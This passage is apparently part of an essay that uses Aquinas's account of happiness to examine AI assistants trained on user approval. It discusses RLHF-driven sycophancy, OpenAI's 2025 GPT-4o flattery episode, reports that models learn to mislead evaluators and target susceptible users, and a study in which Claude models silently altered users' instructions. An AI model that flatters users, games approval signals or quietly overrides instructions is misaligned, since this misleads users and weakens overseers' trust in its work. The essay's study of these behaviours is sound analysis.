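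An obvious objection to this evidence is that satisfaction is not what Aquinas means by happiness. A contented miser could rate his life ten out of ten, and Aquinas would say he was mistaken. Some researchers are careful about this distinction too. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, VanderWeele calls flourishing "an ideal" that nobody perfectly attains in this life. The ratings are also imperfect measures of how people feel about their lives. A person's answer may depend on whom she compares herself with or whether she is thinking about her finances, and the lottery study shows that people can become more satisfied without feeling much happier.

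The reply is sound, but anyone who uses it against the contented lottery winners can no longer cite miserable millionaires as evidence that Aquinas was right.

It also protects only part of what he says. Aquinas's claim that people who get rich come to look down on riches and want something else is about attitudes and desires, which people can report. The Swedish winners are evidence against the first half of the claim, but the second half is still open. Researchers could test it better by asking people how much they think money can do for them and what they most want, then asking again several years after some of them had become rich. If Aquinas is right, the newly rich should think less of money than before and want some other good more. If most of them thought as highly of money as ever and simply wanted more of it, he would be wrong about them, and the miser would be the normal case.

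His claim that no created good can satisfy the will is harder to test. It seems to predict that everyone in this life always wants something more, in which case one person who was fully content for years would refute it. Locke thought people are often content with very little, at least for a while. Aquinas would answer that such people would want more if they understood what they lacked. But he thinks people fully understand this only when they see God, so no survey of living people could show he was mistaken. The claim then depends entirely on his argument about universal good, and evidence about rich people can neither support nor weaken it.

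That doesn't make the claim meaningless, because hedonism is no easier to test. A survey of how much pleasure people have can't show that pleasure is the only thing that is good for them.

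## What user satisfaction can tell an AI system

Psychologists ask people how satisfied they are to learn about satisfaction, while companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use the answers to decide how the next version will behave. A satisfaction signal is any sign of approval a developer collects from users, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a return visit the next day.

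A developer might conclude from such information that users who gain money or position are better off, that answers users approve of are good, and that pleased users have gained something good. Aquinas's arguments about wealth and power bear on the first conclusion, those about honor and fame on the second, and the one about pleasure on the third. The researchers who study AI assistants don't draw on Aquinas, so these applications are new, and the researchers might not accept them.

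### How approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Raters compare answers to the same question, often two at a time, and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. In the most common version, a gap of about 1.1 points means that raters would pick the higher-scoring answer three times out of four.
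3. Developers adjust the assistant so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behavior.

The score predicts which answers raters will choose, whatever their reasons. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score, and training can make the assistant sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

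Many developers now also use written principles and AI judges, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central part. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), training with an AI judge can also increase sycophancy when the judge's instructions treat validating users or avoiding conflict as supportive.

Developers also use approval to test a finished model. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a small number of users and compare its ratings and usage with those of the old one.

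### From money and position to well-being

Some researchers measure AI advice in money. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane found that following it would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. Stanford's business school describes a simulation in which most users over 30 built meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million, while around 40 percent of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 saved.

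Savings are a reasonable test of financial advice, but a developer would be wrong to use them to measure how well users are living. Money is for what it can get, as Aquinas argues in article 1, and a bank balance doesn't show what its owner will get with it. Economists usually agree to this extent, since their models value savings mainly for the spending they allow. MIT Sloan lists among the AI's faults that it recommends too little gradual spending of savings in retirement. A retiree who followed that advice might die with a large balance without having taken the trips she wanted to take.

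A gain in money is still some evidence that a person's life has improved, since the Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives than similar players. But income is so weakly related to feelings that a developer could hardly guess from a user's salary how she felt, let alone whether she was living well.

The argument of article 4, that power is a starting point and people can use it well or badly, applies to gains in position. If an assistant helps a nurse become head of a hospital ward, he can do more for his patients and also more harm. His promotion doesn't show which he will do, and neither does his pleasure in it, because powerful people tend to feel better whether or not they use their power well.

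### From approval to quality

A high rating resembles honor as Aquinas describes it, because it is a sign that a user thought an answer was good. The rating doesn't make the answer good, because a good answer was already good before the user rated it, and a user can rate a bad answer highly by mistake. An answer about the safe dose of a drug, for example, is equally accurate whether a thousand people like it or nobody does.

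Finding out how often users are wrong takes experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about conflicts between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026; preprint 2025). They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's behavior in 51 percent of these cases.

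They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how many points the sycophantic version changed their answers on a seven-point scale.

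| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

If the forum's verdict was correct, participants in the imagined disputes gave higher marks to the reply that misjudged the case. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The live chats are harder to interpret, because the researchers had only one side of each story and some participants may have been right. The experiments also compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones, not neutral ones, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

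In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. They then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was a sign that they felt understood, but a developer who recorded only the choice might easily mistake it for a judgment about the advice.

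OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

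OpenAI's tests had not caught this. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

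Aquinas would trust the judgment of the wise but has trouble saying who they are. OpenAI could at least pick expert testers who knew its published rules for model behavior and had spent a lot of time with the model. Their doubts were still vague. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The way people give ratings causes further problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers built one model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and another to predict whether the user would keep chatting. They found that users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the thumbs-up model learned to score long answers above questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers did not train directly on either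 prediction and used both only to help rank possible answers.

Training on user ratings also changes what approval is evidence of. A rating in a test is an opinion of an existing assistant, but a rating used in training helps shape the next version, much as the idea in the mind of Aquinas's craftsman comes before the product and shapes it. The better this training works, the more likely it is that an answer pleases users because developers selected it for pleasing them.

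*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) summarizes two results from 2025. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained on user feedback can learn to target the most susceptible users when it has access to their traits. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

### From delight to a real good

If Aquinas is right about delight in article 6, a delighted user has, or expects to have, something she takes to be good. Her delight is evidence that it is good, but something that only seems good can delight her just as much, as the chemist with the dirty flask found. A sycophantic assistant can produce the same delight by praising a worthless business plan.

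A thumbs-up is stronger evidence of good advice when users give one to good advice much more often than to bad. The table gives three made-up cases in which 100 people ask an assistant for advice, and 60 get good advice while 40 get bad advice that flatters them.

| Users who approve of good advice | Users who approve of bad advice | Share of approved advice that is good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% |
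| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | 56% |

Without any ratings, a developer would expect 60 percent of the advice to be good. In the first case, approval is useful evidence that the advice is good. In the second, it is not evidence either way, and in the third, it should make the developer slightly less confident in the advice.

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence about which case real conversations resemble. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for disempowerment potential, their term for the risk that a conversation will give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

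They also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three risks. The approval rate was also above average when a conversation showed that the user had adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users had acted on a script or judgment from the assistant in a way that didn't reflect their own values, which they often said they regretted.

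Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it as soon as they saw the result. Others came to believe that someone was conspiring against them, and most of them kept believing it. Aquinas's account explains this difference well. People delight in a good they believe they have, so their delight lasts until they find out they don't have it. Ratings can reveal bad outcomes that users have noticed, but are much less likely to reveal those they haven't.

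Users in the study rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that a standard reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model was therefore less biased than raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent such replies.

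### Coming back for more

Many developers also count how often people return. But people can want something without enjoying it, as heavy smokers can with cigarettes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI companions. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to different versions of it. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager to build a relationship, and others cool and formal.

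In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cool ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of using them brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

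The researchers also found that about 45 percent of participants came to like their chatbot more and to miss it more, which may be harmless, but 23 percent came to miss it more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cool one, one additional person would show this second pattern. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

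In Aquinas's terms, a return visit is evidence of desire but not of delight. These participants fit his claim about disappointment with temporal goods better than the lottery winners do, although, like the miser, they wanted more of the same thing.

People's opinions of an assistant can also change simply because they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close to them the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

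### The case for trusting users

If hedonism is true, a user's satisfaction is part of her well-being as well as a sign of it. A user who enjoys a conversation is better off in that respect, whatever she believes. A hedonist has no objection to flattering the author of a bad novel if she enjoys the praise and never suffers for it.

But the hedonist cares about pleasure over a whole life, and a rating covers a few minutes of it. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans use one of three chatbots, or none, for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people who used the neutral one. By the end, though, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70. A hedonist could count this as a harm that the ratings missed. But the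 gap was small, and the researchers found no difference in how good or bad the two groups felt in general, so a hedonist could also reasonably conclude that the flattery did little harm.

Desire-based theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. People usually know whether they got what they asked for, so on these theories too, satisfaction is good evidence. But the novelist wanted an honest opinion or a good book, and flattery gave her neither. A desire theorist can therefore agree with Aquinas that the novelist is mistaken about how well things have gone. The two disagree about a user who knows the praise is empty and wants it anyway. She gets exactly what she wants, but Aquinas would still say she has gained very little.

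A practical argument for trusting users also exists, and it doesn't depend on either theory. Users know things about their own lives that no developer does. A man whose wife has just died may want company rather than a list of support groups, and his thumbs-up is better evidence of what helped him than a stranger's opinion. Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes have good reason to defer to others, and that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting wish to do so.

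The other available judges make mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. Cheng and colleagues had to rely on Reddit users, though other raters gave them similar results. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

When users like AI advice, they may be right that it is good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI advice with the most popular human advice on Reddit and ranked the AI advice higher overall and on effectiveness. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in only 9 percent of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The figure was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality, so a high rating is probably weaker evidence of good advice on those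 subjects. These rates can change quickly. In a test built from conversations that had previously gone badly, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

Mill would probably side with the users, since his test for ranking pleasures requires judges who have tried all the options, and the 500 people who chose among three chatbots had done so. But each conversation lasted only three turns, which was long enough to learn what the chatbots were like to talk to, though not what would come of taking their advice. If Mill's test also requires experience of the results, the majority's preference for the sycophantic chatbot is much weaker evidence that it is the best of the three.

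Aquinas can accept most of this, and he has no reason to ignore a user's delight. He would object only if a developer treated that delight as proof of a real good, or as the good itself.

### A five-star rating and a higher salary

Nadia, a bookkeeper, asks an assistant whether she should leave her small firm to manage a team of eight at a larger one. The assistant encourages her to go and helps her negotiate. She takes the job, which pays 30 percent more, and rates the advice five out of five. About a quarter of the requests for guidance that Anthropic studied were, like hers, about work and careers.

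| Fact | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the advice | she found it convincing enough to act on | whether it was good advice |
| She gave it five out of five | she thought it was good when she rated it | whether she was right, and whether she still thinks so |
| She earns more | she can afford more | whether the advice caused the raise, and what the money does for her |
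| She manages eight people | she can do more than before | whether she manages them well |

The first fact is weaker evidence than it looks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, so Nadia's willingness to change jobs doesn't show that she weighed the advice with special care.

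People who had followed the advice agreed more strongly that it made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale, but the difference was just as large for people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. At the follow-up, people who had discussed personal problems scored no higher on a broad measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Nadia may be pleased partly because she finally did something, and she might have been as pleased with different advice. But three weeks is too short to judge a change of career, and the benefits of hers might take a year to appear.

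The meaning of her rating depends on when she gave it. If she gave it on the evening of the conversation, she was delighted by a job she only hoped to have. If she gave it a year later, she knew what the job was like, so her five stars are much better evidence. Even then, she can't know whether her old firm would have promoted her if she had stayed, or whether she would have taken the new job without asking an assistant.

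The raise matters more if she was behind on her rent and can now keep her apartment, because the money then meets the kind of need that Aquinas associates with natural wealth. It matters less if she already had enough and now works until nine every evening, has stopped seeing her friends, and is too tired to help the people she manages. She might still give the advice five stars, because she asked about salary. A developer who knows only her rating and her salary can't tell which situation she is in.

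## What AI systems might promote instead, and who decides

If ratings and salaries are poor evidence that users are living well, a developer has to decide what else an assistant should promote. Aquinas's question 2 is only partly useful here. An atheist can agree that money is a means and that power is only as good as its use. But Aquinas thinks people should instead seek the vision of God, which no assistant can provide and many users don't believe in.

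Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, describe a similar gap in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and goals. They call most of this work "negative" because it tries to prevent harms such as manipulation or help with building weapons. They picture an AI system's possible behavior as a landscape in which failures are pits. Safety rules push the system away from the pits but don't draw it toward anything, so it can end up anywhere in a wide middle region that is "not-unsafe". A developer who had only Aquinas's rejections would likewise know only several things not to aim at.

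### Flourishing that users define

*Positive Alignment* calls for AI systems that remain safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Its contributors include researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes flourishing as a life that goes well in many respects, and leaves the details open. AI support for flourishing should allow for different ideas of a good life, adapt to circumstances, and answer to many centers of oversight instead of one company or government. It should also be "user-authored", meaning that people decide for themselves what the system should help them become.

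Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance from imposition. Suppose a man who wants to finish a novel tells his assistant to remind him of it whenever he starts asking about football. This is consented guidance, because he authorized the reminders and they serve a goal he chose. If the developer decided he spent too much time on football and added the reminders itself, that would be imposition, even if the developer was right.

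They also say that rejecting paternalism doesn't commit them to satisfying every preference, appropriate or not. These two positions conflict when someone's considered goal is a bad one. Mill's miser could think carefully about his life and then ask for help hoarding as much money as possible. If the system helps him, it supports what Aquinas considers a mistake about the final end. If it refuses, somebody other than the user has decided which goals are appropriate. Many users will never state a goal, and the developer will decide for them through the default settings.

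The group suggests that aiming at flourishing might also reduce sycophancy, because a system with a good goal would be less likely to flatter people. They argue by analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths and sense of purpose has sometimes reduced psychiatric symptoms. AI systems may not behave the same way, and an assistant trained to support flourishing could learn to flatter people by telling them that they are flourishing.

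### Measuring several goods at once

A developer who wants to help users flourish needs some way to tell whether they are flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues point to VanderWeele's research, including the Global Flourishing Study, which measures character, relationships and finances as well as satisfaction.

Measures like these show what a single rating hides. Nadia, the bookkeeper who took a better-paid job, might score higher on finances but lower on relationships because she had stopped seeing her friends. The approach also fits Aquinas's argument that a rich or famous person may still lack other goods.

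The questions about money fit Aquinas's view especially well. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) says they cover how much people worry about normal monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing. They don't cover how much people own. Someone with a modest income and no such worries could get the top score, and more wealth would not raise it. This is close to Aquinas's idea of natural wealth, which meets needs that have a limit.

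Aquinas would have more trouble with the questions about character, in which people rate whether they act to promote good in all circumstances and whether they can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A vain man might give himself ten out of ten on both, while an honest woman who notices her faults gives herself six. So a survey that covers many goods can still measure people's opinion of themselves instead of the good itself, as a survey of satisfaction can.

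A list of goods also doesn't explain how to trade one for another. If Nadia gains two points on finances and loses two on relationships, an equally weighted total stays the same. Aquinas would deny that the two changes cancel out, since money is a means to a good life and friendship is much closer to being part of one. Grisez's list of basic goods includes friendship and health but not money. Anyone who sets the weights, even equal ones, is taking a view on how money compares with friendship.

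### A Christian benchmark

Skytland and colleagues at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, are explicit about their own view of flourishing, which is Christian. They built a benchmark that scores AI models' answers against that view. The benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. An earlier, general benchmark from 2025 had the same seven dimensions but used criteria meant to suit people of many faiths and none.

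The test has 807 questions. About 43 percent have a correct answer, and the rest ask for advice or judgment. Each model answers each question once, with no follow-up. Other AI models act as judges, each playing a Christian expert on one of the seven dimensions. All seven judges read every piece of advice, so an answer about debt can also gain points for addressing relationships or faith.

The researchers combine the scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A model with 80 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 59. This resembles Aquinas's requirement that a happy person lack no necessary good, though it applies to a model's answers and not to anyone's life. Strength in one dimension can still make up for weakness in another, though less than with an ordinary average, while Skytland and colleagues say it can't.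 If the same model scored 100 on the other six dimensions, its overall score would rise to 72.

They tested 20 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Every model scored 10 to 22 points lower on the Christian criteria than on the general ones. The table shows the averages, starting with the dimension where the models did best on the Christian criteria.

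| Dimension | General criteria | Christian criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | −11 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | −16 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | −21 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | −10 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | −19 |
| Faith | 79 | 48 | −31 |
| Overall | 78 | 61 | −17 |

Which of the 20 models ranked best at supporting flourishing also depended on how flourishing was defined. Two versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tied for first on the general criteria with 85 but scored only 63 on the Christian ones. The Chinese model Qwen3 ranked first on the Christian criteria with 70.

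In one question close to Aquinas's argument, a user has a successful career and a comfortable life but feels a persistent emptiness, and asks how to find a deeper sense of purpose. A typical model suggests mentoring others, keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and reflecting on one's core values. The answer that scores well on the Christian criteria quotes Augustine's line that the heart is restless until it rests in God, and recommends prayer, Scripture and talking with a pastor.

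Aquinas would prefer the second answer, but both are consistent with his case against wealth and honor, since neither tells the user to earn more or look for a bigger title. They differ over what the user should look for instead, which that case doesn't settle. The second answer would probably be useless to a convinced atheist, while the first leaves out what a devout Christian cares about most. A good adviser might begin by asking whether the user is religious, but in a test with only one reply, a model that asked couldn't use what the user told it.

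Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models aren't neutral but default to a "Procedural Secularism" that puts personal choice and emotional well-being first and avoids religious claims. The answers they quote fit this description. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because nobody told the models that the user wanted a Christian answer. The researchers say models can give one when asked, but they leave open how much such an instruction would raise the scores. The 17-point drop therefore measures what models say by default more than what they can say. A Buddhist or Muslim version of the test would probably produce a drop too.

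Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judges may also share biases with the models they grade. The scores come from Gloo's own earlier report, and only researchers vetted by Gloo can see the detailed breakdown. Skytland and colleagues worry that assistants gradually teach people what to value, which they call "digital catechesis", but they accept that a test of single replies can't show whether anyone's values have changed.

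Pope Leo XIV argues in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) that aligning machines with human values is not enough. Aquinas's account of the miser gives one reason to agree, because an assistant perfectly aligned with the miser's values would help him continue making his mistake. But an assistant that corrected him would have to follow some other view of the good, which people would also have to choose. Gloo is open about which tradition's view its benchmark uses. The benchmark gives people outside that tradition no reason to accept the view, and Gloo doesn't claim that it does.

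### Instructions as evidence of what people value

OpenAI leaves most of the choice to users. On October 29, 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new Spec ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

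According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models give directions within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI justified this arrangement in an earlier explanation of the Spec, saying that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

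Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on faithfulness to users' intent in which OpenAI rejects two opposite kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval, as the flattering version of GPT-4o in effect did. The other “privately decides what someone "really" wants”. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might react to facts they have overlooked or a chance to think again. For example, the model can point out that someone might regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

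Asking what people would want after reflection is a more careful standard than a thumbs-up, and it would have helped the users who sent a partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. But Aquinas thinks people can reflect and still be wrong. A miser might read every study of money and happiness and go on hoarding. OpenAI doesn't deny this. It treats instructions as evidence of what people value, which leaves open whether they value the right things.

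The company can't avoid moral judgments altogether, since it decides which harms to forbid and which values to list. To that extent Skytland and colleagues are right that no assistant is neutral. But people who disagree about God can usually agree that poisoning someone is wrong, so refusing to help with a poisoning requires much less agreement about the good life than telling a user that prayer matters more than a promotion at work.

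It is uncertain how well the approach works in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and he contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's guidance for Claude.

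### The objection from paternalism

In one such hard case, Omar, a lawyer with two small children, asks an assistant for a plan to become a partner in his firm within three years and says he is willing to work every weekend. An assistant built on Aquinas's view of wealth and honor might conclude that Omar has his priorities wrong and quietly write a plan that keeps half his weekends free.

Critics would call this paternalism, which overrides people's choices for their own good. Aquinas's appeal to the wise seems to encourage it, because a company that considered itself wise could dismiss every user who disagreed as foolish. If Locke is right that people differ in what makes them happy as they differ in their taste for fruit, any ranking of goods the company chose would also be wrong for many users.

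The number of users makes this worse. When an uncle tells Omar to spend more time at home, Omar knows who is speaking and can ask someone else. But Laukkonen and colleagues cite a count of more than a billion people using AI systems every month, so one company's ranking of goals could reach a large part of the world at once. They warn against systems with hidden moral assumptions that push users toward a narrow set of values under the guise of kindness.

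Assistants sometimes override users without telling them. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks, all lawful and clearly stated, such as drafting agreed payment terms or a personnel policy. Models could suggest changes separately from the draft, but Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent. The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8 percent. For legal tasks, the rate was 70.8 percent for the two Claude models and 19.9 percent for the rest. AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the changes, and in about three quarters of these cases it admitted that it had substituted its own judgment.

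These tasks concerned contracts and company policies, so they don't show how often assistants rewrite people's plans for their own lives. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but users can't judge a change they don't know about. Omar would have the same difficulty if an assistant revised his plan to free up his weekends without telling him.

### What Aquinas's argument supports

Aquinas considers wealth and power legitimate as means, for example to generosity and good government, so his case against them gives an assistant no reason to treat Omar this way. As a partner, Omar could pay for his children's education, train younger lawyers properly and take on clients who can't afford his fees, which are all reasons to help him. The argument counts against a developer who records Omar's promotion as proof that Omar's life is going well.

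The argument that money is a means doesn't rely on the judgment of the wise either, so a developer can accept it without having anyone rank users' goals. Aquinas's account of happiness also gives a reason not to choose for people, since he thinks they reach happiness through acts of their own will. An assistant that tricked Omar into spending Saturdays at home would give his children more of his time, but it wouldn't make him a more devoted father.

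This reply defends the argument of question 2, but Aquinas's wider ethics is less accommodating. He calls it greed to want more wealth than one's condition of life requires. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he says the purpose of law is to make people good, although he doesn't think it should forbid every vice. A developer who adopted all this might well build a paternalistic assistant, but someone can accept that wealth is a means and reject the rest.

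Paternalism can also return through training. If a developer rewards an assistant for users' scores on close relationships instead of for their raises, the assistant may learn to discourage people from moving abroad or taking demanding jobs, even though nobody told it to rank their goals. A broad measure of flourishing is safer as a check for harm than as a training reward. If people's friendships suffered after months of using an assistant, the developer would have a reason to find out why. But a developer who kept only the versions that scored well would still be selecting for whatever raises the score.

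In Omar's case, the assistant could point out that his plan leaves almost no time with his children, ask whether he has allowed for that, and then write the plan he wants. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position similarly, as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes. Aquinas might find this too little if Omar cares only about money and rank, since Aquinas would think Omar was wronging himself.

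If Omar asks whether becoming a partner will make him happy, the assistant can say more. According to Constantin, OpenAI lets its models take a side when a user asks, and doesn't want them to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The assistant could tell Omar that people with more power tend to feel better, but that people whose desire for money and status outweighs their other goals tend to feel worse. It could also ask what he wants to do as a partner.
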